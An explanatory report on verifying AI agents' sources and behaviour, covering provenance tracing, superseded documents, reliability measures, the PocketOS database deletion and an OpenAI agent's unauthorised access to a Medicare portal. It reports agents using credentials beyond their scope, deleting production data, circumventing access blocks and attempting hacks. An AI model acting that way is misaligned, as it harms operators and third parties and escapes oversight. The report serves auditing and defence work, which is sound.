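# Verifying the data sources and behaviour of AI agents in critical operations

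## What has to be verified, and the terms used

An AI agent is a language model that pursues a task over several steps by calling outside programs such as databases, search engines and command lines. Organisations use agents to change code, manage databases and carry out multi-step procedures. Agents act on what they look up, so anyone who relies on one needs to know which data it consulted, whether those data were the right ones, and whether it will behave the same way when a mistake could have serious consequences. Verification means establishing these things from evidence. The wording of an answer is poor evidence for any of them, because a fluent sentence reads the same whether the figure in it came from a current document, an obsolete one or none.

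### The agent run

In a hypothetical example, a technician at a chemical plant asks a maintenance agent for the maximum pressure of pump P-12. The plant's document store holds two manuals for this pump. The older manual gives 16 bar. After the plant fitted a weaker seal, the engineering department issued a new manual with a limit of 12 bar, but nobody deleted the old file.

The run begins with instructions, which consist of the technician's question and a standing text in which the operator describes the job, lists the available tools and sets rules. The model generates text from this input. Part of that text can be a request in a fixed format, in this case a search of the document store for "P-12 maximum pressure". A program that engineers call the harness carries out the request and adds the result to the model's input. A request, together with its arguments and its result, is a tool call.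 The model then continues from the longer input. It may open one of the manuals, search again with other words, or stop and write an answer. An agent with wider permissions could also enter the maximum pressure it found as the limit in the pump's controller.

Cao, Driouich and Thomas (2026), in *Beyond Task Completion*, sort an agent's actions into reads, writes and communications. Searching the store is a read. Changing the controller is a write, because it alters the state of a system. Telling the technician "12 bar" is a communication. Reads need to be checked for privacy and permission, writes for compliance with policy and for reversibility, and communications for agreement with what the agent retrieved.

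A trace is the record of an agent's whole run. *From Agent Traces to Trust* (Wang, Zhang and colleagues, 2026), a survey of 71 works, includes in the trace the instructions, search queries, retrieved documents, tool calls and their outputs, intermediate claims and the final response. Provenance adds the relations between these items, often as a graph. For example, it can show which passage a figure came from and which file contained that passage.

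### Five questions about one answer

Suppose the agent answers "12 bar" and cites the new manual. The figure is right and so is the document. An engineer who has to decide whether to rely on the agent still faces five separate questions:

- What did the agent read? The search may have returned both manuals or only one, and the agent may have opened a full document or seen only a two-line extract.
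- Was the source authoritative? An authoritative source is the one that the organisation has designated as correct for a given fact, with an owner and a current version. For P-12 this is the new manual.
- Does the source support the answer? A supported claim is one that the content of a given source bears out, whether or not the agent used that source.
- Did the source produce the answer? A citation is faithful if the source influenced the answer. It is unfaithful if the model attached it afterwards to a figure that came from elsewhere.
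- Would the agent do the same next time? One run shows what happened once.

The answers can differ. The old manual fully supports "16 bar", but that claim is wrong for the plant. The new manual supports "12 bar" even in a run where the agent never opened it. Wang and colleagues point out that a tool's output can influence a decision without justifying it, and that a false item in an agent's memory can cause an action without providing any support for it.

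The evidence differs too. A log from the harness shows that the search returned both files, but not whether "12 bar" matches the text of the manual. A person, or a second language model acting as grader (an LLM judge), has to compare the two. Influence is harder to establish because it usually requires running the task again without the document, or with an altered copy, to see whether the answer changes. Wang and colleagues therefore label recorded links as instrumented if the harness emitted them, inferred if a person or model judged them afterwards, and declared if the agent reported them itself. They rate declared links as the weakest. These include the agent's own citations and any written account of its reasoning, since a model can cite a passage it did not use.

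### Where authority comes from

The two pump manuals look alike, and both bear the manufacturer's name and state a limit plainly. They differ because of a decision by the engineering department, which owns the document, gave the new version its number and set the date from which it applies. The old manual was finished before that decision, so a reader cannot tell from a cover marked "Revision C" whether a Revision D exists.

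Bacellar (2026), in *Controlling Authority Retrieval*, defines this formally. One document supersedes another if it is later, if the two share a subject, and if a rule of the field links their types, as when a recall notice overrides a drug approval. A document is active if no other document supersedes it. These conditions do not depend on how well a document matches a question, which is what ordinary search measures. Search software converts the question and each passage into lists of numbers and returns the passages whose numbers are closest to the question's. In Bacellar's example, an engineer asks whether a flaw in the software library lodash is still unpatched. The original warning matches the question closely and states that no fix is available. The release note with the fix, from two months later, uses different vocabulary and ranks 420th out of 2,300 documents.

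The pump manuals pose the opposite problem, because they share nearly all their wording. *Self-Aware Vector Embeddings for Retrieval-Augmented Generation* (2026) gives the example of a policy that changes from "30 days" to "60 days". Both versions score almost identically against a question, so a search without information about time cannot distinguish them. *VersionRAG* (Huwiler, Stockinger and Fürst, 2025) measured the effect on software documentation with many versions. On 20 questions about a specific version, ordinary search led to a correct answer 55% of the time, while a system that stored the version of every passage and filtered by it answered all 20 correctly. The test was small, and it was easier than the plant's case, where the technician's question names no version. The plant's store would also have to record which manual is in force.

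A memory store can hold that information, but an agent may still follow a revoked rule if the information never reaches the model. Shen, Toyoda and Leung (2026), in *Revoked but Still Authoritative*, loaded a revoked policy and its replacement into five agent-memory systems, which keep facts between sessions. In one scenario, the old rule let a single reviewer approve a software release and the new rule did not. Two of the five systems returned both records, one of them only after its default filter was switched off, and these two systems ranked the revoked record first in every scenario. The stores had marked the old rule as revoked, but the application passed only the text of each record to the model. Across nine models, agents took the unsafe action in 699 of 1,620 trials (43.1%). Telling the model to disregard superseded facts lowered the rate only to 37.2%, because the model could not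 see which fact was superseded. Filtering out revoked records before they reached the model lowered the rate to zero.

The rate varied widely around the average. It was 81.0% in scenarios where the agent's instructions contained no rule on the matter and 12.9% where they prohibited the action outright, although the two groups of scenarios also differed in other ways. The pump question belongs with the first group because no standing rule would give the agent the right pressure. More capable models were not reliably safer. The revoked policies had come from the organisation itself, so a check on the origin of records would have accepted all of them even though they no longer applied.

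Even a good model may not recognise the better source by reading it. Pradhan and Goley (2026), in *Trust, but Don't Verify*, tested six models, including GPT-5.4 and Claude Opus 4.5, on workplace discussions in which four sources disagreed about a number. One source sometimes backed its figure with impossible statistics, such as a margin of error far too narrow for the sample size. When asked to review a claim with that flaw on its own, every model identified the flaw at least 95% of the time. Within the discussions, however, impossible statistics still increased the source's influence by about 74% as much as valid ones did. Prompts that named the exact checks to perform made some models more sceptical of both impossible and valid statistics.

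*Whose Facts Win?* (Schuster, Gautam and Markert, 2026) found that 13 open-weight models generally favoured governments and newspapers over individuals, but that repeating a claim from a less credible source could reverse the preference. Three copies of the old manual might therefore outweigh one copy of the new one, though the experiment used older models and fictional facts. *The SMeL Test* (2025) attributes models' difficulty in judging sources to their training on text without records of where it came from, which means they have to tell sources apart mainly by style.

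Search systems can supply some of what the model lacks. *From Ranked Documents to Reliable Contexts* (2026) describes an industrial system that grades websites by type of publisher, with government sites at the top and company sites below them, and estimates the date of a document's content to the day. The system does not yet recover a document's period of validity or version history. It would give both pump manuals the same grade, and a later date alone does not prove that one replaced the other. The department has to record each document's owner, version, period of validity and replacement, and the retrieval step has to use that record.

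### What a correct answer leaves open

The agent may have read "12 bar" in the new manual, recalled it from training data about similar pumps and added the citation afterwards, or seen both figures and picked one more or less at random. All three runs would pass a test that compares the final answer with the correct value, but only the first gives any reason to trust the agent with the next pump. If the technician had asked about a property that the new seal left unchanged, even a run based entirely on the old manual would have passed.

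Cao and colleagues measured how often AI agents achieve a good outcome through a bad procedure. They ran three models, GPT-5, Kimi-K2-Thinking and Mistral-Large-3, on simulated customer-service tasks for an airline and a retailer, four times per task. An LLM judge examined each run for six kinds of fault, including disallowed actions, invented policies, claims about actions that the agent never performed, and figures that did not match the retrieved data. Between 27% and 78% of the successful runs, depending on the model and the domain, contained at least one fault. On the retail tasks, Mistral-Large-3 had a higher success rate than Kimi-K2-Thinking, 68% against 61%. Counting only successes without a fault reversed the order, with Mistral-Large-3 at 16% and Kimi-K2-Thinking at 27%.

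The judge was GPT-5, which was also one of the models under test. To check its judgements, the researchers read all 131 suspect successes in the airline domain and confirmed about 94% of them. This suggests that false alarms were limited, but it does not estimate how many faults the judge missed. A misquoted rule also disqualifies a success just as a forbidden refund does, so the percentages measure how common faults were, not how much harm they would have done.

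An agent can also answer correctly despite a fault in retrieval. Bacellar gives credit only if the answer is right and the search results include, for every superseded document, one that supersedes it. An agent that found only a superseded manual but happened to answer correctly would get no credit.

### Three meanings of "unpredictable"

People who call an agent unpredictable may mean different problems, each of which needs a different test. *Towards a Science of AI Agent Reliability* (Rabanser, Kapoor and colleagues, 2026) distinguishes these problems using ideas from aviation, nuclear power and other fields where failures are dangerous.

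One complaint is that the agent varies between runs. Asked the same question ten times, it might answer "12 bar" seven times and "16 bar" three times. One cause is random sampling during text generation. Consistency is the degree to which repeated runs of the same task give the same outcome, steps and cost. An agent that answers "16 bar" every time has a consistent outcome even if that answer is wrong. Steps matter even when the outcome is stable, because an auditor who has checked one route to the answer has not checked the others. Rabanser and colleagues treat robustness separately, as the ability to keep performing when conditions change, for instance when the technician rephrases the question or a database returns its columns in a new order.

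Another complaint is that the agent fails without warning. The relevant property is calibration, the match between an agent's stated confidence and how often it is right. When a well-calibrated agent states 80% confidence in each of many answers, about 80% of them are correct. If the agent states the same confidence in "16 bar" as in "12 bar", the technician cannot tell which answers to check and must check all or none of them.

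The remaining complaint is that the agent acts outside its permitted range, as when a technician asks what the pressure limit is and the agent changes the controller. The agent could do this in every run and be rightly confident that the change would succeed, so measuring consistency and calibration would not reveal the problem. The verifier has to check whether the agent complies with stated constraints. Rabanser and colleagues measure how often an agent breaks a constraint separately from how severe the consequences are, and keep both out of their overall reliability score. Otherwise, an agent that behaves safely 99% of the time and causes a catastrophe in the remaining 1% would earn a good average.

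### What makes an operation critical

A critical operation is work in which a wrong action is costly, dangerous or hard to reverse, however easy or difficult the question behind it. If the technician reads "16 bar" on a screen and checks it against the plate on the pump, the error wastes a minute. If the agent writes 16 bar into the controller of a pump whose seal tolerates 12, the seal may fail before anyone reads the trace. The question, the model and the document are the same in both cases, but in the second the agent has permission to write to the controller and nothing checks its answer before it takes effect.

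Bad data caused large failures in critical systems before AI agents came into use. The essay *The AI Agents of Tomorrow Need Data Integrity* cites the 2003 blackout in the United States and Canada, in which a control-room process failed to refresh properly. The blackout affected 55 million people and caused more than $6 billion in damage. In 2023, a corrupted database file led the US Federal Aviation Administration to halt all departing flights.

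Engineers in such fields set the tolerable failure rate according to the severity of the failure. Rabanser and colleagues cite the Federal Aviation Administration's target of one catastrophic error per billion flight hours. Repeated trials of an agent cannot demonstrate a rate anywhere near that low. If the maintenance agent answered 300 independent test questions without a mistake, its true error rate could still be as high as about 1%, at 95% confidence. That may be good enough when a technician can check the answer against a plate, but if the agent has write access to the controller, the plant also needs to limit what a wrong answer can do.

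## Two incidents: a deleted production database and unnoticed access to government files

On Friday 24 April 2026, a coding agent working on an unrelated task deleted the production database of PocketOS, a small company whose software handles reservations and payments for car-rental firms. Eight weeks later, an experimental OpenAI agent looking for a figure on government spending gained access to non-public files on a statistics portal of Medicare, Australia's public health insurance scheme. Both agents were working on ordinary tasks, and no attacker was involved. The founder of PocketOS knew of the deletion within minutes, but Services Australia, the agency that runs the portal, learned of the access from an email twelve weeks after it happened.

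### The deletion at PocketOS

According to the founder, Jer Crane, in *An AI Agent Just Destroyed Our Production Data. It Confessed in Writing*, the agent was Cursor, a commercial coding tool, running Anthropic's Claude Opus 4.6. It was working in the staging environment, a separate copy of the system where developers test changes, when it ran into a mismatch between access credentials. It tried to fix this by deleting a volume, a virtual disk at Railway, which hosts PocketOS's systems.

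A program needs a token, which works much like a password, to delete a volume through Railway's programming interface (API). The agent searched for a token and found one in a file unrelated to the task. Crane had created that token to add and remove web domains, but the agent used it to send Railway a single deletion request. Railway carried out the request without asking for confirmation, deleting the production database. According to Crane, this took nine seconds.

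Railway's reply, *Your AI wants to nuke your database. Guardrails fix that* by Mahmoud Abdelwahab, confirms the sequence of events but disagrees with Crane about the token. Crane writes that Railway tokens can't be restricted to particular operations or environments, so every token gives full access. Abdelwahab writes that Railway also offers tokens limited to a single workspace or project, and that this one had the widest scope available. He concedes that the token creation process did not make the choice clear, and that the easiest option gave more access than the work required. In both versions, PocketOS unknowingly kept a token with access to its whole account in an ordinary file.

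Crane believed the backups were gone too. Railway stored them on the same volume, and its documentation warned that wiping a volume deletes them. The latest copy he could restore was three months old. On Saturday, customers arrived at rental firms that had no record of their bookings, and Crane spent the day helping the firms rebuild reservations from payment histories, calendars and confirmation emails. On 27 April he posted that Railway had recovered the data, as Tom's Hardware reported in *Victim of AI agent that deleted company's entire database*. Abdelwahab writes that the customer has all its data back. Railway keeps extra copies off site in case of disaster, and the deletion request had made the backups look unavailable in the customer interface.

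Some later records still give the first version of events. The OECD's *AI Coding Agent Deletes PocketOS Production Database and Backups in 9 Seconds* (2026), a public incident monitor entry whose summary is labelled "AI generated", mentions a 30-hour outage and significant data loss. The 30-hour figure probably comes from Crane's post, which he wrote 30 hours after the deletion. A month after the recovery, *Agent-Inflicted Damage* (Halamish and Tokarev, 2026), a study by the security company Cyera, still described some of the data as permanently lost. An agent asked about the incident today could cite either document for a claim that Railway and Crane have since corrected.

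### What the agent did not look up

The agent did not find out whether the volume held production data, whether anyone could undo the deletion, or whether PocketOS wanted the volume deleted, although an authoritative source existed for each answer.

The agent later wrote that it had guessed the deletion would affect only staging, and had not checked whether other environments shared the volume. Railway's records show which environments use a volume, and the token gave access to the whole account, so the agent could probably have found this out with a single query.

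Whether the deletion was reversible was harder to look up, because the answer depended on how the agent sent the command. In *Postgress volume lost*, a thread on Railway's support forum, a customer asked for data from a volume deleted on 13 April, eleven days before the PocketOS incident. A Railway employee replied that the 48-hour recovery window described in the volumes documentation applied only to deletions made through the web dashboard. According to the API documentation, deletions made through the API were permanent. An agent that had read only the volumes page would have found a genuine Railway document that seemed to show the deletion was reversible, although the API page was the authoritative one for this deletion.

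A statement from a senior person at the company was not a reliable substitute for that page. When Crane alerted Railway's chief executive, Jake Cooper, Cooper replied that such a deletion should not be possible and that the company had tests for it. Abdelwahab describes the deletion as normal behaviour for the API, which checked the sender's token and ran the command, as it did for any automated script. Cooper may have meant only that nobody should be able to delete production data so easily, but anyone who took his reply as a description of the system would have been misled.

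Railway has since changed the API so that volume deletions take effect only after 48 hours. The delay does not protect against every destructive command. In *accidental DROP SCHEMA CASCADE on production Postgres, no dashboard backup*, a Railway customer, docrocket-mad, asked for help after a command to the database itself had erased its contents. The customer was told that this case lacked the safeguards of the PocketOS case, and that Railway could do nothing unless the customer had made or enabled backups.

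The remaining fact to check was whether the agent had permission for the deletion. Railway accepted the token, so the agent was technically able to delete the volume, but that did not show that PocketOS wanted it to. Crane had created the token for web domains, but Railway's system did not restrict it to that use, and the agent could have learned the token's purpose only by asking him or a colleague.

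### What the agent's explanation proves

Crane later asked the agent why it had deleted the database. The agent wrote that it had guessed instead of verifying, that nobody had asked it to delete anything, that it had not read Railway's documentation, and that it had violated every principle it was given. Crane calls this a confession. It is also what Wang and colleagues call a declared record, the weakest kind of evidence about a run. The model wrote it after the deletion, in answer to a question that implied it was at fault, and the account may be plausible without matching what led to the deletion.

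An investigator with the full trace could check some of these statements. If the trace contains no request for Railway's documentation, the agent did not open it during the run. The instructions show whether anyone asked for a deletion. But the trace may not show whether the agent guessed, because the model could have generated the deletion request without writing anything about staging and production, and then supplied the distinction when Crane asked for a reason. Crane's post includes the deletion request and the explanation but not the rest of the trace, so his readers cannot check even the simpler statements.

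The agent's statement that it broke rules is only partly supported. It quoted a rule against destructive or irreversible commands in git, a program developers use to manage versions of their code. The deletion request to Railway was not a git command, so it violated the rule's evident purpose but not its wording. The agent also quoted a rule against guessing, which is broad enough to cover the case, but the only evidence that it guessed is its own statement. Crane reports that the quoted rules are consistent with Cursor's published instructions and his own project's settings. This supports the claim that the rules existed, but doesn't show how clearly they prohibited the deletion.

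Rewording the rule might help if it had a gap, but it would not help much if the agent ignored a clear prohibition. A third possibility is that the agent would have acted differently in most repetitions of the same task, but one run is not enough to tell. Crane argues that written instructions are only advice to a model, and that the hosting company must enforce limits through its tokens and its API. A token that could change only web domains would have stopped this deletion under any of the three explanations.

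### Access to the Medicare portal

The agent at PocketOS checked too little before it acted. The OpenAI agent chose an appropriate source but accessed more of it than it was allowed to. In June 2026, OpenAI was training and evaluating an experimental internal model without the full safeguards of its public products. It gave the model research questions like those users might ask and expected it to answer from published statistics. One question was about government spending per person on medicines for skin conditions in communities in the state of Victoria.

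OpenAI described the run in a statement of 28 September, *How we will do better for Australia* (2026), much of which appears in IT-Online's *OpenAI promises to do better after Australian breaches* (2026). The model had difficulty finding the figure. While searching the Medicare Statistics Reporting Service, it found a way to gain non-public access, which it used to examine technical information and source code. OpenAI says the model was still trying to find the original figure and that nobody had authorised these steps.

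Services Australia is responsible for Medicare, so its portal was an authoritative place to look for the figure. A check on the source alone would have found nothing wrong, and neither would a check on the final answer if the agent had returned the correct figure. The fault lay in how the agent obtained access. Australia's prime minister, Anthony Albanese, said that the portal had blocked some of the agent's requests and that the agent had found a way around the blocks (Information Age, *OpenAI agent hacks Medicare web portal*). Those blocks were also authoritative information about what the agent was allowed to read. After the incident, the evaluation researcher Rebecca Johnson said in The Straits Times' *OpenAI Australia data breach reinforces PM Albanese's AI safeguards push* that tests should examine the methods agents use as well as whether they complete their tasks.

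Emails and text messages tabled in the Australian parliament show fairly precisely when events happened. The times below come from Information Age's *Inside OpenAI's Medicare breach* (2026) and are in Australian Eastern Standard Time. Many accounts date the access to 18 June because that was the date in the United States.

| Date | Event |
|---|---|
| 19 June, about 4–5 am | After failing to obtain non-public data from the Australian Institute of Health and Welfare, the agent gains access to the Medicare portal |
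| By 12 August | OpenAI's security team documents the incident internally |
| 10 September, 2.42 am | OpenAI emails an inbox that Services Australia set up for security tips from the public |
| 11 September, 2.12 pm | The agency's security staff find the email in a daily sweep |
| 15 September | The agency confirms that the vulnerability exists |
| About 19 September | The Prime Minister's office and the National Cyber Security Coordinator learn of the incident |

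TechRadar's *'This situation is obviously unacceptable'* reports that 84 days passed between the access and OpenAI's email. OpenAI had not identified the incident for about 55 of those days, and for the remaining four weeks it knew but had not told the agency. The agency took less than 36 hours to read the email.

OpenAI's account of what the agent accessed also changed. In its email of 10 September, OpenAI said the agent had accessed parts of internal program files and settings, a list of files, and a small test file that the agent had created and read back. It said it had found no evidence of access to credentials. When the government made the incident public, an OpenAI spokesperson mentioned aggregate health statistics and internal file names. In its statement of 28 September, OpenAI said the agent had retrieved credentials, among other items, and had also run commands and written files.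 In all three accounts, OpenAI said it had found no access to patients' records.

A continuing review could explain the change. But an agency that relied on the early finding of "no evidence" would have had less reason to replace its credentials. To judge such a finding, the recipient needs to know how much of the trace the investigators had read and what they searched for, and ideally needs the trace itself. OpenAI did offer Services Australia supporting evidence in its first email.

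Early reassurance about three other Australian bodies also proved too broad. The deputy prime minister, Richard Marles, said that the agents' interactions with them appeared entirely normal and involved only public information. OpenAI later said that the statistics retrieved from the Australian Institute of Health and Welfare appeared to have been public, but that agents had also tried and failed to bypass the institute's access controls. At the Victorian health department, agents used an exposed access key to query a reporting system, and OpenAI could not say how much of the information the department had meant to make available. At the New South Wales crime statistics bureau, a public mapping tool returned configuration data and operational logs.

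### Why the deletion was noticed and the access was not

The deletion at PocketOS removed data that rental firms needed to serve their customers, so Crane did not need a monitoring system to discover it. He contacted Railway within ten minutes. If he had been asleep, the firms would have told him.

Because reading a file leaves it in place, the Medicare portal kept serving statistics and its ordinary users had no reason to complain. The remaining evidence was in technical records, which somebody had to search. Those records may not have looked alarming, since the portal exists to answer requests from the public and the agent had used its public reporting interface, without an account or password. A security team watching for stolen passwords or unfamiliar users would have found neither.

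People noticed the deletion because the missing data stopped their work. Writes that don't disrupt anything can go unnoticed, just as reads can. The OpenAI agent also wrote a file to the Medicare server, and this went unnoticed because no service depended on the file. An agent that altered one figure in a table could escape notice for the same reason until somebody compared the table with its source.

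OpenAI also had records of its agents' runs, but it reviewed earlier training and evaluation activity only after its agents attacked the AI company Hugging Face in July. According to Information Age, the review covered billions of runs. Keeping these records let OpenAI reconstruct events later, but the record of the Medicare run was of no use until somebody searched it. By its own assessment, OpenAI's current monitoring would have detected the activity and alerted staff for urgent review. The company has also blocked live internet access in these research environments and serves agents stored copies of web pages instead. This measure does not rely on detection, because an agent that reads a stored copy cannot send commands to the original server.

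Outsiders can sometimes find what both the developer and the website's owner have missed. The Jamaica Gleaner's *OpenAI says its models engaged with US government websites* (2026), an Associated Press report, describes an investigation by the research lab Transluce, which used data on the open web. Transluce found that agents apparently from OpenAI had attempted a simple hack on a US Department of Education website. The attempt failed, and the department found no evidence of any impact on its website or databases, though a search for damage will not necessarily reveal a failed attempt. Transluce could not clearly attribute some of the other activity it found to OpenAI. A website's records may not identify the agent that sent an unusual request, but the developer's trace connects the request to a particular run.

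Most of the activity OpenAI had reviewed by then was routine research on public web pages. This makes detection harder because an investigator has to find a few improper requests among many legitimate ones that begin in the same way.

### How common such incidents are

Halamish and Tokarev tried to count such incidents from public reports. They collected 7,246 records from September 2023 to May 2026, drawing on the AI Incident Database, OECD trackers, security journalism and practitioners' accounts. They cleaned and grouped the records with a series of prompts to Claude Opus 4.7, then reviewed the results by hand. This left 344 cases relevant to companies. In 188 of them, by their count, an autonomous system caused harm directly in a company's production systems without any attacker.

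One of their cases is an outage of about 13 hours at Amazon Web Services, Amazon's cloud business, which affected systems that customers use to analyse their cloud costs. They summarise a press article reporting that an internal coding agent, while troubleshooting, chose to delete and recreate part of a production environment. As in the PocketOS case, the agent used deletion as a repair. But the summary does not specify what permissions the agent held or whether an engineer had approved the step, so it gives little basis for dividing responsibility between the agent and the people who configured its access.

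The total of 188 is hard to reproduce from the published categories. Halamish and Tokarev list 59 cases of poor access control or bypassed safeguards, 22 of exposed data and 137 of real-world damage, which add up to 218, not 188 or 344. Within the damage category, they report 65 deletions and 23 hidden failures of data integrity in the text, but 69 and 29 in a chart on the same page. Cases may belong to more than one category, but Halamish and Tokarev do not explain the difference.

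The selection is also broad. Some examples rest on a single user's report to a public bug tracker, such as one about an agent that deleted large parts of a Windows drive. Another concerns Sears Home Services customer records exposed through a publicly accessible database. That exposure may have been an ordinary configuration error, and it differs from an agent choosing a destructive action. Cyera sells data-security products, including types of control that the study recommends, so it has an interest in a large total, though many of the underlying reports are open to public examination.

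Halamish and Tokarev found 27 cases from January to November 2025 and a sharp rise from December, which they attribute to companies giving coding agents more autonomy. The figures fit that explanation, but they would also fit a growing number of agents failing at a constant rate, or greater interest from journalists. Distinguishing between these explanations would require knowing how many tasks agents carried out in each period. The study does not include that number, so it cannot be used to estimate the chance that an agent will cause damage on a given task.

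The proportions between the categories are also not reliable estimates of how often each kind of failure occurs. The researchers acknowledge that their collection favours incidents dramatic enough for someone to report, and that it almost certainly undercounts failures that leave no visible trace. Deletions make up nearly half of the real-world damage in the study, perhaps partly because they are the easiest failures to notice.

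## Recording what an agent read: PROV-AGENT at Oak Ridge National Laboratory

OpenAI could reconstruct the Medicare run weeks later because it had kept the trace. A chronological list of events is enough to find an improper request. Tracing an error to its source is harder, because an agent may read dozens of items before it acts, and the order of events does not show which items it used in each step. Provenance systems record this while the agent runs. Researchers at Oak Ridge and Argonne national laboratories in the US designed one such system, PROV-AGENT, for scientific and industrial work involving AI agents. It builds on W3C PROV, a general standard for describing where data came from.

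### The W3C PROV model

The World Wide Web Consortium (W3C), which sets technical standards for the web, published PROV in 2013. *PROV-DM*, which sets out its data model, describes provenance as information about the entities, activities and people involved in producing a piece of data or a thing. Readers can use this information to judge the result's quality and reliability.

An entity is a piece of data or another thing, such as a manual. An activity is a process that takes some time and involves entities. The documentation of prov, a Python library that implements the standard, gives running a program and editing a document as examples. An agent bears some responsibility for an activity or an entity, and may be a person, an organisation or a piece of software, so the term covers more than AI agents. In the pump example, the technician, the engineering department and the maintenance agent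 are all PROV agents.

Relations connect these items. An activity used the entities it took as input and generated the entities it produced. One entity derived from another if its content came from the other's. Suppose the engineering department wrote the new pump manual by revising the old one, and the maintenance agent later ran a tool that extracts limits from manuals. The revision used the old manual and generated the new one. The extraction used the new manual and generated the figure "12 bar". A program can follow these relations backwards from the figure to the extraction, the new manual, the revision and finally the old manual.

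If the tool misread 12 as 21, the wrong figure would still derive from the new manual, and the graph would have the same shape as it would for a correct reading. Wang and colleagues therefore treat derivation and support as separate relations.

### How PROV-AGENT extends the model

PROV has no specific types for prompts, language models or tool calls. Souza, Gueroudji and colleagues (2025), in *PROV-AGENT*, add them as subtypes of PROV's three basic types, using concepts from the Model Context Protocol (MCP), a widely used standard for connecting models to tools and data:

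- Prompts and model responses are entities.
- Each request to a model is an activity. It uses a prompt and a description of the model, including its name, provider and settings, and it generates a response.
- Each tool execution is also an activity. It has its own inputs and outputs and can draw on one or more requests to a model.
- The AI agent is a PROV agent, and the graph attributes the responses and tool outputs to it.

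The same graph also records computing steps that involve no AI, along with data on the machine that ran them and the resources they used. According to Souza and colleagues, some agent frameworks already recorded prompts and responses, but typically kept them apart from the rest of the workflow. An engineer could look up what the model wrote but could not trace its effects through later steps.

The researchers built PROV-AGENT into Flowcept, an open-source program for collecting provenance. A programmer places a one-line marker, called a decorator, above the code of each tool to record its inputs and outputs whenever it runs. The programmer also sends requests to the model through a wrapper, which records the prompt, the response and the model's details. Flowcept can also collect data in other ways, such as from databases and message streams, but a tool that no method covers does not appear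 in the graph.

This first version identifies the AI agent only by a name and a number. The data model can also record the versions of the agent's tools, but the implementation does not. If someone changed a tool's code between two runs, the graph would not show the change.

### Tracing a decision at the 3D printer

Souza and colleagues apply PROV-AGENT to a system that Oak Ridge is developing for a metal 3D printer. Sensors collect data on each layer as the printer builds a part. A physics simulation uses these data to predict how different control settings would affect later layers, and an evaluation step scores each option. An AI agent running OpenAI's GPT-4o receives the scores, along with its earlier decisions and any guidance from the user, and chooses a setting. Each choice feeds into the next, so one mistake can affect the rest of the part.

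If an engineer suspects the decision for layer 2, a query can follow it back to the first input:

1. The decision leads to the tool execution that generated it.
2. That execution used the scores and simulation results for layer 2, as well as the decision for layer 1.
3. The scores lead to the evaluation step, and the simulation results lead to the physics model.
4. The physics model used the sensor data for layer 2. The sensor software generated these data using the experiment settings that a scientist had entered.

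Another branch leads from the tool execution to the GPT-4o request, which includes the exact prompt and response. The engineer can compare the values at each point. For example, if the evaluation step gave an option a score of 0.6 but the prompt contains 0.9, the error arose before the model received the data. If the prompt contains the correct scores but the response misquotes them, the model made the error. If the sensor data contain an impossible temperature, every later step may have worked as designed on a false input.

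A query can also run forwards, from a decision to the layers it could have affected. The decision for layer 2 is an input to the decision for layer 3, and so on through a print that can have thousands of layers, so a forward query from an early decision may return most of the part. An inspector still has to find out which of those layers have defects.

Each of the error-tracing examples starts with a decision that somebody has already identified as surprising or faulty. The graph helps explain the decision but does not detect it. In one example, a user requests the reasoning behind a decision, and the system returns the explanation the model wrote, which may differ from the process that produced the decision. Users can also query the database in ordinary language through another AI agent, but an auditor would have to check that agent's answers against the underlying records.

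The evaluation is preliminary. The live connection between the sensors and the simulation was not yet finished, so the researchers ran their queries on a workflow that imitated the planned one across several computing sites. The demonstration showed that the recorded links can answer these questions, but the researchers report no measurements of how much time or storage the recording adds, and they did not test how often engineers find the right cause with it.

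### Comparison with OpenTelemetry

Many companies already monitor their software with OpenTelemetry, an open-source project that standardises data about running programs. Its basic unit is the span, which records one operation with its start time, end time and named attributes. Spans can contain other spans, so a search can appear inside the agent run that started it. The connected spans form a trace.

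OpenTelemetry's *Semantic conventions for generative client AI spans* specify what to record about model calls, document searches and tool executions, and its *Semantic Conventions for GenAI agent and framework spans* do the same for creating and invoking agents. Both make recording the content of these operations optional. A standard trace of the P-12 question could include the agent's version, the model, the document store it searched, the names of its tools, the duration of each step and the amount of text processed. It would not include the technician's question, the manuals the search returned or the answer.

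If the plant switches on the optional fields, the trace can also contain the search text, the arguments and results of tool calls, and all messages to and from the model. For each document a search returns, the conventions call for at least an identifier and a relevance score. They do not require a version number, so if the plant saved the new manual under the old one's identifier, an auditor might not be able to tell which text the agent received.

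| What an auditor wants to know | OpenTelemetry | PROV-AGENT |
|---|---|---|
| Which documents did the search return? | Identifiers and scores, if the operator switches this field on | The search tool's output, if a programmer has marked the tool |
| What text did the model receive? | All messages, if switched on | The prompt, if the request goes through the wrapper |
| Which step used the result of an earlier step? | The auditor has to work this out from the order, nesting and content of the spans | The graph contains an explicit link |
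| Does the document support the answer? | Requires a separate judgement | Requires a separate judgement |
| Did the document influence the answer? | Requires a further test | Requires a further test |

The missing links matter most when an agent acts on what it reads. Wang and colleagues give the example of a log that shows an agent opening a web page and later sending an email, but not whether the recipient's address came from the page, the user or the model. With the optional fields on, an investigator could search the page for the address, but the search would fail if the model had rewritten or combined the information. PROV-AGENT records which prompt a request used, but it treats the prompt as one item and does not link individual sentences to parts of the response.

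The OpenTelemetry conventions are still changing. The database company Greptime (2026) reports that they gained a span for document searches only in version 1.40. The generative-AI conventions are now in a separate repository (OpenTelemetry, *Moved*). In *OpenTelemetry GenAI Conventions*, an article for the software vendor TrueFoundry, Boyu Wang (2026) writes that this repository still had no official release on 21 August 2026. Two suppliers can therefore both claim to follow OpenTelemetry while using different field names, so a company that combines their traces needs to know which version each one follows.

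### Records from the runtime, from a judge and from the agent

Wang and colleagues distinguish instrumented, inferred and declared links, and a provenance graph can contain all three. For example, the maintenance agent might answer "12 bar" and cite the new manual. The harness's record that it passed the manual to the model is an instrumented link. An LLM judge's finding that the manual supports the answer is an inferred link, and the agent's citation is a declared one.

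Declared links are the weakest because they come from the same model whose behaviour is in question. The harness records operations that it carried out itself, and other people can repeat a judge's comparison of two texts, but nothing similar ties the agent's statement to the process that produced its answer. Declared links can still point a reviewer to a passage worth checking.

More detailed logging does not make a declared link stronger. A log can show that a step "used" an item in the sense that the item was part of the step's input. If the search returned both pump manuals, the model used both in this sense, even if only one affected the answer.

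Wang and colleagues recommend that organisations whose agents may later face an audit log each step, then spend the remaining budget on the ability to replay runs and on a consistent procedure for judging whether a source supports an answer. Logging every fragment of text that the model generates would cost more without showing which source influenced the answer or whether that source supports it. This advice follows from their definitions, and they did not test it by comparing audits. It also assumes that the run can be replayed. Replaying the PocketOS run would require a copy of the company's systems from before the deletion.

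### Data that enters through memory

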